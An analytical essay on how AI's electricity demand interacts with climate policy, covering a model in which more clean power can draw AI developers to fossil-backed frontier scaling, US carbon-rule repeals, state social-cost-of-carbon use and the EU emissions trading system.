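The factor η is greater than 1 because AI also benefits people other than its developer. ξ is the value the government puts on a ton of carbon dioxide, and d0 is the carbon already in the atmosphere in excess of some safe level. Frontier AI prevents a share b of the damage, and less capable AI prevents proportionally less. V(y) is the cost of building clean capacity. This cost rises faster than capacity because builders use the best sites first.

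The government works out what the developer would do at each level of clean capacity, y, and picks the level that gives the highest welfare.

### When more clean power brings more fossil power

The developer's response depends on whether value grows at least as fast as electricity use, that is, whether λ is at least 1 + α. Suppose frontier AI is worth $8 billion a year and needs 100 terawatt-hours, and electricity use rises with the square of capability. Also suppose clean power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and fossil power $100.

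If value rises with the cube of capability, half-capable AI is worth only $1 billion, and its 25 terawatt-hours cost $1.25 billion even on clean power. Frontier AI run entirely on fossil power would cost $10 billion and lose money. With little clean power, the developer therefore builds nothing. At about 39 terawatt-hours of clean capacity, a modest model run entirely on clean power becomes profitable. Just above 41, the savings from clean power make frontier AI more profitable than the modest model, so the developer builds it instead and buys the remaining 59 terawatt-hours from fossil plants.

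If value rises only in proportion to capability, the last steps to the frontier add less value than their electricity costs. The developer stops at 0.4 on fossil power and at 0.8 on clean power.

| Clean capacity (TWh) | Capability, value rises with the cube | Fossil power (TWh) | Capability, value rises in proportion | Fossil power (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 6 |
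| 40 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 42 | 1 | 58 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

When value rises cubically, increasing clean capacity from 40 to 42 terawatt-hours leads the developer to add 58 terawatt-hours of fossil power. Beyond that point, more clean capacity replaces fossil power without changing how capable the AI is. If frontier AI were worth $12 billion instead of $8 billion, the developer would build it with fossil power alone, and clean capacity would only replace fossil power.

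Gui and Dai call it market-led scaling when λ is at least 1 + α and resource-led scaling when it is smaller.

### What a worse climate does to the government's choice

In this model, a higher d0 means there is more damage for AI to prevent, so the government wants more capable AI. It doesn't make an extra ton of emissions any more harmful.

Under market-led scaling, the government gets frontier AI by supplying enough clean power to trigger the jump to that level. More clean power beyond that point can't make the AI any more capable, so the government stops building once the next wind farm costs more than it saves, and fossil plants supply the rest of the power. Gui and Dai call this the adaptation trap because worse climate damage strengthens the case for allowing frontier AI that still runs partly on fossil power.

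Under resource-led scaling, the developer won't pay for fossil power to scale AI much further, so the pace of scaling depends on clean power capacity. A government that wants more capable AI has to build more of that capacity, and in the adaptation pathway, worse climate damage leads it to do so.

### Four calibrated cases

Gui and Dai fitted the model to data for the United States, China and the European Union, and added a case with European technology and energy costs but a US-sized market. They set 1 + α to 2.47 and b to 0.15 in every case. "Fossil power" here means ordinary grid power, with each region's carbon intensity. Its cost is the region's average electricity price (Frankfurt's for the EU) plus an allowance for developers' dislike of price swings.

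| | US-like | China-like | EU-like | EU-like, US-sized market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of frontier AI (θ) | $109 billion | $34 billion | $19 billion | $109 billion |
| λ | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Electricity at the frontier (TWh) | 326 | 275 | 311 | 311 |
| Clean power, per MWh | $50 | $48 | $65 | $65 |
| Grid power, per MWh | $88 | $151 | $146 | $146 |
| Value of a ton of CO₂ | $40 | $13.50 | $95 | $95 |
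| Capability chosen | 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 1 |
| Clean share of AI's electricity | 0.6% | 71.7% | 100% | about 12% |

The last clean share comes from solving the model with these inputs, as do the step-by-step figures below.

In the US-like case, running frontier AI entirely on grid power would cost about $29 billion, compared with a value of $109 billion. The developer scales to the frontier whatever the government does, so worse climate damage doesn't affect scaling. The government adds only about 2 terawatt-hours of clean power. The same happens with European costs and a US-sized market, although scaling there is resource-led. A large enough market can therefore outweigh electricity costs under either kind of scaling.

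Worse damage leads the developer to use fossil power only in the China-like case. This happens when d0 reaches about 8.8 billion tons, roughly what the atmosphere gains in half a year. Just below that level, the government's best choice is to supply about 78 terawatt-hours of clean power, and the developer stops at a capability of 0.6 and uses no fossil power. Just above it, the government supplies 197 terawatt-hours, and the developer goes to the frontier and takes another 78 terawatt-hours from the grid, which causes about 48 million tons of emissions.

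At the switching point, the extra clean capacity costs about $24.5 billion a year and the new emissions do about $0.5 billion of damage. The benefits equal these costs, with the economy gaining about $17.9 billion and AI preventing an additional $7.1 billion of climate damage. A worse climate raises only the $7.1 billion, so it makes the frontier the better choice.

In the EU-like case, the developer would reach a capability of only 0.11 on grid power. If there were no past carbon (d0 = 0), the government would supply about 5.5 terawatt-hours of clean power, enough for a capability of 0.2. It would supply 20 terawatt-hours if d0 were 1 billion tons, and 83 if d0 were 5.3 billion tons, which would raise capability to 0.585. Capability would stop there because any further increase would be worth less than the clean electricity needed to achieve it.

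### What carbon price would change the US-like case

The $40 a ton in the US-like case is the average of California's permit price, about $28, and a $52 fee proposed in a Senate bill. Gui and Dai calculate that the developer's cost of fossil power would have to rise by 283.6 percent before the government would choose to supply all of the AI's electricity from clean sources.

They don't convert that into a carbon price, but their inputs imply one. A rise of 283.6 percent on $88 is about $250 per megawatt-hour, which at 0.367 tons per megawatt-hour equals a carbon price of about $680 a ton. A price of $190, the EPA's central SCC, would add only $70 per megawatt-hour, or 79 percent. Solving the government's condition directly with the rounded inputs gives a lower requirement, nearer $560 a ton, but both estimates are far above $190, which matters more than the exact number.

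With a $190 tax, the best clean share in the US-like case rises from 0.6 percent to about 10 percent. That figure is too high, because the model counts the tax as a loss, while a real government would collect the revenue. If the government instead values damage at $190 without imposing a tax, the share reaches only about 2 percent.

The China-like case responds much more. If its government valued a ton at about $130 or more, instead of the $13.50 permit price there, it would build enough clean capacity to supply all of the AI's electricity, and the trap would disappear.

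I would not read the $680 as a forecast of what clean power for US AI would cost.

In the model, the last megawatt-hour of clean power in the US-like case costs about $470, more than seven times the first. Gui and Dai based how steeply the cost rises on four large Chinese solar projects. The model also seems to count construction twice. Its $50 for clean power is the price of a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract that already has to repay the builder, and V(y) then adds the building cost again. By comparison, US power emissions fell by about half at roughly $23 a ton in the Union of Concerned Scientists' grid model.

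### Cheaper renewables, competition and intermittent supply

AI might make clean power cheaper to build and connect, for example through better grid management. WU Vienna's *AI's race for power could turn big tech into energy system innovators* (2026) suggests that data center investment could speed up clean energy innovation under the right policies. In the China-like case, if frontier AI cuts the cost of clean capacity by 10 percent, the switch to fossil-backed frontier AI comes sooner, at 5.5 billion tons instead of 8.8, and the clean share stays at 71.7 percent. The clean share rises only once the cost cut exceeds 14.4 percent. A 20 percent cut raises it to about 88 percent, and a cut of about 24 percent is enough to eliminate fossil power. Similarly, under market-led scaling, subsidies for clean power make frontier AI cleaner but bring it on earlier.

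Gui and Dai also modeled two developers who compete on capability and then on price. Splitting the market lowers the reward for reaching the frontier, so each developer gives more weight to the cost of electricity. In markets of intermediate size, at least one of them runs entirely on clean power. In the US-like case, both reach the frontier partly on fossil power once θ passes about $170 billion. Gui and Dai measure θ by private AI investment in the United States, which reached $286 billion in 2025. Their model leaves out a race in which the leader takes most of the market, which could push developers to scale faster.

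The basic model assumes that clean plants run all the time. Real wind and solar farms don't, and *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) calls the resulting gap the timing wedge. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts around the clock and contracts for a 400-megawatt solar farm that runs at full power a quarter of the time. Over a year, the farm produces as much electricity as the data center uses. But the data center can use only a quarter of that output as it is generated, so it gets the other 75 percent of its electricity from whatever other plants are running.

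Golden and colleagues also looked for this in the data by comparing areas near AI companies' data centers with similar areas before and after major model releases. They found that nearby fossil plants generated hundreds of gigawatt-hours more, about what 45,000 households use in a year. The estimate is rough because their plant data end in 2023 and they rely mainly on release dates, since companies rarely say when or where they train a model.

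When Gui and Dai add intermittent supply, market-led scaling always causes some emissions, and the adaptation pathway can fail too. In the EU-like case, with clean plants available 80 percent of the time, AI would use about 27 terawatt-hours if clean capacity were ample, including more than 5 from the grid. With no clean capacity, it would use only 1.4. Clean power would therefore raise emissions by making a larger AI industry worthwhile. Batteries can fix this, but they add to the cost. If storage and other measures turn only half of a plant's potential output into dependable supply, the same dependable electricity costs about 2.5 times as much to build.

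### How far to trust the result

Gui and Dai estimated λ for each region by comparing its AI investment in each year from 2023 to 2025 with its best score that year on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images and text in many subjects. Three data points per region provide almost no statistical information, so they can't show that any region is market-led or resource-led. The 95 percent range for the US λ, for example, runs from −19 to 26. When Gui and Dai used the prices of AI models instead of investment, China and the EU swapped categories, while the US stayed market-led. They treat the figures as scenarios, and labels such as "EU-like" are best read the same way.

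The China-like case also depends on the allowance for price swings. The average grid price there is about $119 per megawatt-hour, and the allowance adds $32. Without the $32, going to the frontier on grid power alone would be barely profitable, so the developer would always do it and worse climate damage would no longer change the outcome.

The assumption that frontier AI prevents 15 percent of climate damage comes from Deloitte's projection for infrastructure losses in 2050, and much of that benefit may be possible without frontier models. If frontier AI prevented only 5 percent, the switch in the China-like case would come at about 26 billion tons instead of 8.8 billion. If it prevented nothing, d0 would not affect the government's choice.

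That exposes a larger weakness, which is that damage in the model rises linearly with the stock of carbon. In DICE and the EPA's models, an extra ton does more harm in a hotter world. Adding this would give a government facing a worse climate a stronger reason to avoid fossil power, which could weaken or reverse the trap. The game also has only one period, so it leaves out the later effects of the emissions that the government accepts. And each region's government counts the benefit of preventing damage from the whole stock of carbon, though much of that benefit would go to other countries.

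US investment data suggest that clean supply is doing better than the model's 0.6 percent. In *Powering AI*, Heiss, Sautner and Schmid compared areas with many data centers to other areas before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Plans for new power plants grew faster near the data centers, and most of the added capacity was solar farms and batteries. Gas plants built on site for data centers increased slightly, but a decline in gas plants for the grid offset the increase. The extra clean investment was concentrated near data centers whose operators had pledged to reach net zero emissions, a motive that Gui and Dai's developer doesn't have.

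More recent plans include much more gas. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), developers had announced over 115 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by October 2026, nearly all of it since the start of 2025. Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, so much of the rest may never be built. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) also forecasts record additions of clean power, while gas competes for the same new demand. Developers pay extra for on-site plants to start sooner, as expected in the US-like case.

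The model leaves out the limits on fossil power, which is scarce too because turbines and grid connections are in short supply. Suppose a developer wants 100 terawatt-hours and can get only 30 from gas plants. The first 70 terawatt-hours of clean power go to extra AI, and the gas plants keep running as before. Clean power starts to replace gas only after that. During a shortage, a government that adds clean power therefore increases AI use without reducing emissions, unless it also limits or taxes the gas.

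## How US agencies and states weigh the costs

In Gui and Dai's game, the government puts a price on every ton of carbon, even if the price is low. US federal agencies have mostly stopped pricing carbon since 2025. At least 15 states still use the social cost of carbon (SCC) in some of their decisions, so a state regulator can assign a higher cost to a gas plant built for data centers than a federal agency would.

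### How climate damage left federal decisions

In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group behind the federal SCC and withdrew its estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies what to do instead, in a memo known as M-25-27. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, gave these instructions:

- If no statute requires an agency to consider greenhouse gases, it should take them out of its rules and permit decisions.
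- If a statute does require it, the agency should do the legal minimum and count only effects inside the United States, unless the law demands more.
- If an agency estimates tons of emissions because an appeals court requires it, it should not convert the tons into dollars.
- If an appeals court finds that a statute requires tons or dollar values, the agency should consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence," which means declining to follow a court's ruling in other cases.

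An appeals court issued the 2008 ruling that first pushed agencies to value carbon, so agencies may now resist that kind of precedent. Clark expected "few to none" cases in which an agency still has to use dollar values. In those cases, the agency should follow 2003 budget office guidance, which recommends discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

Clark's reason is uncertainty. The memo lists eight unknowns, including future population, economic growth, technology and the right discount rate, and concludes that dollar figures would mislead the public. In 2023, the EPA varied most of these across 10,000 futures to get a range of estimates. Agencies still estimate in dollars what a rule will cost companies, though those forecasts depend on several of the same unknowns.

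M-25-27 changed how agencies count climate damage, but the EPA went further in February 2026 and gave up much of its authority to act on it. The agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the basis for its limits on emissions from cars. It did so mainly on legal grounds. President Trump said the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion, made up of nearly $1.1 trillion from cheaper new vehicles and about $200 billion from buying fewer electric cars and chargers. But the EPA's own analysis found that ending the vehicle standards would cost more than it saved, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

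The EPA has also started to leave health damage from ordinary air pollution out of the calculation. In January 2026 it set new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines. The Biden administration had proposed requiring selective catalytic reduction on most new turbines, and expected this to cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032. The final rule requires it only on large plants and cuts emissions by up to about 300 tons. Reilly (2026), in *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push*, reported that the EPA broke with its usual practice by putting no dollar value on the health gains from less ozone and fine-particle pollution.

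The EPA rejected the wider requirement because it was not "cost-reasonable." But the agency put no value on health in the rule, so readers can't tell from it whether the controls would have been worth their cost. The turbine study at Southaven suggests that they are worth it for a turbine used at the site for 30 years, but not for one removed after a year or two.

### What the 2024 power plant standards required

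The largest of these decisions came on September 14, 2026, when the EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. The standards were strict for coal plants that planned to run for decades and for new gas plants that would run most of the time:

| Type of plant | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Coal plant closing before 2032 | None |
| Coal plant closing by 2039 | Burn 40 percent natural gas from 2030 |
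| Coal plant running after 2039 | Capture 90 percent of its carbon dioxide by 2032 |
| New gas plant running more than 40 percent of the time | Capture 90 percent of its carbon dioxide by 2032 |

According to GAO, when the EPA issued the standards, it estimated that they would cost $980 million a year and bring $14 billion a year in climate benefits and $6.3 billion a year in health benefits, at a 2 percent discount rate. Benefits were therefore about 20 times costs, and would still be about six times costs if carbon were valued at zero. On these numbers, removing the social cost of carbon could not alone justify the repeal, and the EPA also had to leave out the health benefits or find much higher costs.

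### What the EPA counted when it repealed them

The impact analysis for the EPA's June 2025 proposal put no dollar value on climate damage, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The analysis did estimate health costs of up to $130 billion through 2047, but the EPA left them out of its headline result. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, pointed out these costs in *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025).

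The estimated savings, meanwhile, kept growing:

| Source of the estimate | Savings |
|---|---|
| 2025 proposal, compliance costs | $19 billion |
| 2025 proposal, all costs of building and running plants, at 3 percent | $53 billion |
| 2026 final rule, at 3 percent | $160 billion |
| 2026 announcement | up to $310 billion |

The $19 billion is close to the total of the 2024 estimate of $980 million a year, so the proposal mostly reused the old costs as savings. The $160 billion comes from GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. A change in subsidies explains part of the increase. In 2024 the EPA expected utilities to make most of the required investments anyway, because a 2022 law subsidized them. In July 2025 Congress cut the subsidies for wind and solar power, which made the standards more expensive to meet. E&E News' *Zeldin says he's saving industry. EPA documents tell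 a different story* had predicted that the cuts would lead to larger savings from a repeal and far more emissions.

The jump from $160 billion to $310 billion is harder to explain. The EPA's fact sheet gives no discount rate or time period for the larger number. It lists lower compliance costs, cheaper electricity, a lower cost of living, and carbon capture tax credits that the government would no longer pay. Cheaper electricity overlaps with lower compliance costs because it is largely the same saving passed on to customers. The tax credits pay for part of the equipment counted in compliance costs, so they belong in the total only if those costs are what companies pay after receiving the credits.

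The fact sheet gives no dollar figure for climate or health damage. Officials described the link between power plant emissions and harm to health as too uncertain to regulate, and wrote that even eliminating all carbon dioxide from US power plants would have "no meaningful effect" on the climate. But a small share of the problem can still do a lot of harm. US power plants emitted about 1.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2022, which does about $285 billion of damage at the EPA's own 2023 value of $190 a ton.

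The fact sheet also projects that coal production for power plants will rise "by more than 10 times." Ten times the coal power generated in 2023 would exceed all the electricity the country now uses, so the EPA must be comparing with a future in which the standards had closed most coal plants. On that reading, the EPA expects the repeal to keep a lot of coal power running, and the savings it announced don't account for the damage from that coal.

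### What Resources for the Future found

Roy and Palmer, economists at Resources for the Future (RFF), filled in the missing side for the 2025 proposal. Roy and Palmer (2025), in *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards*, simulated the US electricity market through 2050 with and without the standards. They included the cut in clean energy subsidies and a newer demand forecast that grows twice as fast as the one the EPA had used. The results are present values in billions of 2024 dollars, at a 3 percent discount rate:

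| | Central case | High demand | High gas price | Low gas price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in compliance costs | $75 | $97 | $118 | $68 |
| Health damage | $204 | $252 | $476 | $157 |
| Climate damage | $149 | $261 | $497 | $109 |
| Net cost of repeal | $278 | $416 | $856 | $198 |
| Damage as a multiple of savings | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

Health damage alone is more than twice the savings in every case, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the SCC. Roy and Palmer chose a fairly low SCC of $104 per ton emitted in 2030 (in 2020 dollars). The EPA's 2023 value for 2030 emissions, about $230 per ton, would raise climate damage in the central case to roughly $330 billion.

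The high-demand case comes closest to the world AI is creating, although Roy and Palmer based it on a forecast of electric cars and heating, with no separate estimate for data centers. In the central case, the coal plants that the repeal keeps open mostly replace gas, and emissions through 2050 are 1.7 billion tons higher than under the standards. With high demand, the coal plants replace wind and solar farms that developers would otherwise have built, and the increase is about 3 billion tons. Faster growth in demand therefore increases both the emissions the repeal causes and its value to power companies.

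In the 2030s, the repeal would save households $19 to $24 a year, while the cuts to clean energy subsidies would cost them $87 to $121 a year.

The study covers the proposal, not the final rule, which left some efficiency standards in place while the EPA seeks to repeal them separately. It also omits the cost of maintaining old coal plants, which would reduce the savings. Its savings estimate of $75 billion is less than half the EPA's final figure of $160 billion. If the EPA's figure is right and RFF's damage estimates stay the same, the damage is still about twice the savings in the central case. If the savings are $310 billion, the two are close, and the repeal comes out ahead in the low gas price case. But if the savings are larger because more coal plants stay open, pollution will also be higher, so it would be a mistake to hold the damage fixed.

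### The case for repeal

The best argument against the standards concerns carbon capture, and it doesn't require ignoring climate change. In comments to the EPA, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that only one US coal plant had ever used the technology. Plants also have to pipe the captured carbon dioxide to underground storage, and none of the four large pipelines then proposed had a permit. Regulators had refused three of them. If plants can't install the equipment, they have to close, which costs much more than the EPA estimated in 2024. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, also supported repealing the carbon capture requirements, according to *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026).

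R Street also thought the standards could raise some emissions. A company that wanted one gas plant running 80 percent of the time could instead build two that each run 40 percent of the time and avoid the capture requirement. Plants built to run less often usually burn more gas per unit of electricity.

R Street's objection to the benefits is weaker. It recalculated the climate benefits using an older social cost of carbon that counts only damage inside the United States, at discount rates of 3 to 7 percent. This reduced them from $270 billion to between $1.2 billion and $7.3 billion, less than the $19 billion cost. But the comparison leaves out roughly $120 billion in health benefits over the same period, which go almost entirely to Americans.

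The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025) argues that closing coal and gas plants early risks shortages, because demand is rising and these plants can run whenever the grid needs them. The PJM grid's failure to buy enough capacity gives this concern some support. However, a coal plant can be valuable in the few hours when a grid is short without being worth running all year, and year-round operation causes most of the pollution.

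R Street warned the EPA against denying that it could regulate carbon dioxide from power plants, one of the options the agency was considering. R Street thought courts might reject that position, and that the uncertainty would discourage investment in plants that take longer than one presidency to pay off. It preferred a replacement rule requiring plants to burn fuel more efficiently. On the day of the repeal, the EPA instead proposed to abolish all its remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants, arguing that Congress never gave it the authority to set them.

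#### AI demand as a reason

AI gives the repeal much of its political appeal, but the fact sheet doesn't mention AI. In the June 2025 proposal, the EPA kept the demand forecast from 2024, which left out most of the recent growth from data centers. Roy and Palmer called this inconsistent, since rising demand was a reason for the policy. The EPA's updated 2025 reference case, which it used when it repealed stricter mercury limits in February 2026, includes demand from data centers and AI.

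Energy experts interviewed for *Trump's 'largest deregulatory action ever' in the power sector* (Blum, 2026) said the action's biggest immediate effect would be to keep old coal and gas plants viable for longer to help supply data centers. Dan Romito, a consultant at Opportune, called coal a "stopgap" that could serve for three to five years, until new nuclear and geothermal plants are ready.

The 2024 standards already allowed a stopgap of about that length. A coal plant could have run through 2031 with no new requirement, as long as its owner committed to closing it then. The repeal also lets coal plants run for decades after that, and lets new gas plants without carbon capture supply data centers around the clock. The change for gas plants probably matters more for AI. A utility building one in 2027 would have had to plan either to capture its carbon by 2032 or to run it less than half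 the time, which suits a data center badly.

Opponents such as Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, argue instead that the growth of data centers makes the standards more necessary. RFF's high-demand case supports them on emissions, but it is weaker evidence on whether utilities could have built enough carbon capture in time.

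#### The lawsuits

Health and environmental groups sued on September 17, 2026, the day the EPA's repeal of climate rules for power plants appeared in the Federal Register. They argue that the EPA can't withdraw required limits without replacing them. Twenty-one states and four cities, led by New York, filed their own challenge on October 1 in the same federal appeals court in Washington (Plumer, 2026, *States Sue Over Trump's Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). The court had not ruled on the merits by November 3, and the repeal was due to take effect on November 16 (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

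If a court rules that the EPA used poor reasoning, the repeal would go back to the agency. A ruling that the EPA has no authority over these emissions could stop later administrations from limiting them without a new act of Congress, so the agency's legal argument could have more lasting effects than its estimate of savings.

### How states put the SCC into a utility's plan

State regulators can still count the damage. In many states, a utility has to file a resource plan every few years, which forecasts demand for 15 or 20 years and compares combinations of power plants that could meet it. Colorado, Minnesota and Washington require their utilities to include the SCC in the comparison, and each state wrote its own value into law:

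- Colorado's 2019 law tells regulators to use the most recent federal estimate, but no less than $46 per short ton, or about $51 per metric ton. The minimum matters now that the federal government has no estimate.
- Washington's 2019 clean energy law fixes the value to a federal table from 2016, at a 2.5 percent discount rate. That is about $76 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.
- Minnesota's 2023 law adopted the EPA's draft estimates, with a central value of $190 for 2020.

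These values rise for later years. Suppose a utility needs more electricity for a new data center and has three options. It can keep an old coal plant open for $45 per megawatt-hour, build a gas plant for $85, or build wind and solar farms with batteries for $110. The coal plant emits 1 ton per megawatt-hour and the gas plant 0.4. The table adds the carbon cost at each value:

| Value of a ton | Old coal plant | New gas plant | Wind, solar and batteries | Cheapest |
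|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, federal practice | $45 | $85 | $110 | Coal |
| $51, Colorado's minimum | $96 | $105 | $110 | Coal |
| $76, Washington | $121 | $115 | $110 | Wind, solar and batteries |
| $190, Minnesota | $235 | $161 | $110 | Wind, solar and batteries |

The choice switches from coal to the clean option at a carbon cost of $65 a ton. Customers pay for the chosen plant but not the carbon cost, which is used only to compare options. For the 100-megawatt data center described earlier, which uses 631,000 megawatt-hours a year, the clean option costs $41 million a year more than coal and avoids 631,000 tons of emissions a year. At $190 a ton, the avoided damage is worth about $120 million. The tariff determines whether the data center or other customers pay the $41 million.

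Minnesota has already tested this on a real utility. In February 2025 its regulators approved a long-range plan for Xcel Energy, the state's largest electric company, which expected new demand from data centers. The plan adds 3,200 megawatts of wind power, 400 of solar and 600 of batteries by 2030, and keeps Xcel's nuclear plants running. It also includes some new gas capacity for peak demand. The plan fits the bottom row of the table, but the SCC was not the only policy favoring it. Federal tax credits made wind and solar cheaper at the time, and another Minnesota law requires utilities to supply only carbon-free electricity by 2040. Those two policies might have produced much the same plan with carbon valued at zero.

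The social cost of carbon (SCC) has less influence once a plant is built, because grid operators choose which plants to run each hour by operating cost, which in most states includes no charge for carbon. A developer that builds a gas plant on site may avoid the SCC comparison, because the plant isn't part of any utility's plan. If a state applies a high SCC to utilities but has no similar test for on-site plants, data center developers have a reason to generate their own power.

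### Federal orders for data centers and coal plants

The federal government can also change which plants run by speeding up permits or ordering a plant to stay open. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to accelerate permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and for the equipment that supplies them. The order lists gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar farms. It directs agencies to look for projects they can exempt from detailed environmental review. The administration treats delay as the problem to reduce. An exempt project usually gets no estimate of its emissions, and under M-25-27 an agency that does estimate them must limit the analysis to the legal minimum.

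Delay has a cost, as the price developers pay for on-site power shows. But a faster permit also means pollution starts sooner, and the order gives agencies no way to compare the cost of delay with that of earlier pollution.

The Department of Energy has ordered coal plants to stay open under an emergency section of the Federal Power Act. The section lets the department order a plant to run, for up to 90 days at a time if the order conflicts with environmental rules. The department used it in May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell plant open, and renewed that order in August and November. In a July 2025 study, the department estimated that the country would need about 100 gigawatts of new supply for peak hours by 2030, half of it because of data centers.

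The department weighs the risk of a blackout. It must also by law limit environmental harm as far as practicable, but it doesn't have to put a dollar value on that harm. By a rough estimate, running the Campbell plant, which has a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts, at half power for 90 days in place of gas plants would add about 900,000 tons of carbon dioxide, or $170 million of damage at $190 a ton. At the rate of the first five weeks, the net cost to customers over the same 90 days would be about $75 million.

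The total is about $245 million, not counting harm from fine particles. If each megawatt-hour lost in a blackout costs customers $10,000, the order would have to prevent about 24,500 megawatt-hours of blackouts in 90 days to be worth it. That equals about 17 hours of the plant's full output, on a grid designed to have one shortage in ten years. Keeping the plant available but running it only when the grid is short of power would provide most of the same protection with a small fraction of the emissions.

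## How Europe and China weigh the costs

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS) is a cap-and-trade system that covers power plants, heavy industry, and some aviation and shipping. Coal and gas plants have to buy a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and this cost reaches data centers through their electricity bills, whether or not regulators consider the climate when approving a site. China also has a carbon market, but without a fixed cap, and its planners rely more on steering where companies build.

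### Why a new data center may add no emissions under a cap

If the 100-megawatt data center from earlier, which uses 631,000 megawatt-hours a year, opens in Germany and runs on power from gas plants, those plants emit about 252,000 more tons a year and need a permit for each ton. The EU doesn't issue extra permits, so the plants must outbid other companies for them. The price rises until another company, perhaps a Polish coal plant or a Spanish steel mill, finds it cheaper to cut emissions than to keep its permits, and total emissions stay at the cap. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed pushes the water to another.

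While the cap holds, multiplying the data center's tons by the social cost of carbon would overstate the harm. The cost to others is what they spend cutting 252,000 tons a year, or about €20 million at recent permit prices. Permits for December 2026 traded at €79.11 (about $90) a ton on July 17, according to S&P Global. At that price, permits add about €32 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a gas plant.

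The EPA's central SCC is about $240 a ton in 2026 dollars, so the permit price of about $90 is a little over a third of the estimated damage. Another company offsets the data center's emissions, so the data center isn't causing $150 a ton of unpaid damage. But if the EPA's estimate is right, the cap is too loose. The EU could issue one fewer permit, which would cost whoever has to cut about $90 and avoid $240 of harm.

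### When the cap doesn't hold

The waterbed effect depends on a fixed supply of permits, but the EU's supply responds to demand. When companies hold more than 1,096 million unused permits, the EU withholds permits equal to 24 percent of that surplus from auction over a year and places them in a reserve. When the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, it withholds the amount above 833 million. The EU then cancels any permits in the reserve above 400 million.

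Extra demand therefore affects how many permits the EU cancels. Suppose the data center's gas plants use 252,000 more permits this year, and other companies cut their emissions by only 52,000 tons in response and cover the rest with saved permits. The surplus shrinks by 200,000. At the 24 percent rate, the reserve takes in 48,000 fewer permits in the first year and about 112,000 fewer over three years. The EU would have cancelled those permits, but companies can now use them. If the surplus is in the middle band, all 200,000 remain available. The economist Grischa Perino described this flaw in 2018.

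The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wants to stop cancelling surplus emissions permits, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. It also wants to cut the reserve's intake rate to 12 percent after 2030, according to the law firm Linklaters. A new data center would then add less to total emissions, because the permits it keeps out of the reserve could have returned to the market anyway. But total emissions could still end up higher, because the permits the EU would otherwise have cancelled would stay available.

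Governments can also raise the cap. It now falls each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed historical baseline, and will fall by 4.4 percent from 2028, which would bring it to zero around 2040. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the decline to 3.7 percent a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent from 2036 to 2040, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The plan also includes buying 260 million foreign carbon credits from 2036. The analyst Mark Lewis calculated that plants covered by the system could keep emitting for nearly a decade longer than under the current rules, according to OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*.

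Each percentage point of the baseline equals roughly 20 million tons a year, so the slower decline in the cap would allow about 1.3 billion more tons over the 2030s. EU data centers used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the IEA expects 114 by 2030. If gas plants supplied all of that growth, they would emit about 18 million tons a year, or 180 million over a decade, which is about a seventh of the extra emissions the slower decline would allow.

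Growing demand for electricity makes carbon permits more expensive, which makes the emissions cap harder to keep. But industry has put much more pressure on the cap than data centers have. In November, EU governments and the Parliament provisionally agreed to give about 121 million extra free permits to energy-intensive industries that might otherwise move abroad (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). A leaked compromise on the larger reform included further concessions on free permits and foreign credits (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026).

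On-site power plants are exempt from the cap only if they are small. The ETS covers sites that can burn fuel at a rate of 20 megawatts or more, which is enough to generate about 8 megawatts of electricity, so the operator of a gas plant that powers a large AI data center has to buy permits. A developer could avoid this by using dozens of small engines, because units below 3 megawatts don't count toward a site's total. A second EU carbon market, due to start in 2028, should cover most of the fuel burned in such engines.

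### What EU data centers have to disclose

The EU also regulates data centers directly, though so far it mostly requires reporting. Since September 2024, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use to an EU database, with reports now due every May 15, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The public can see totals by country, but not figures for each site.

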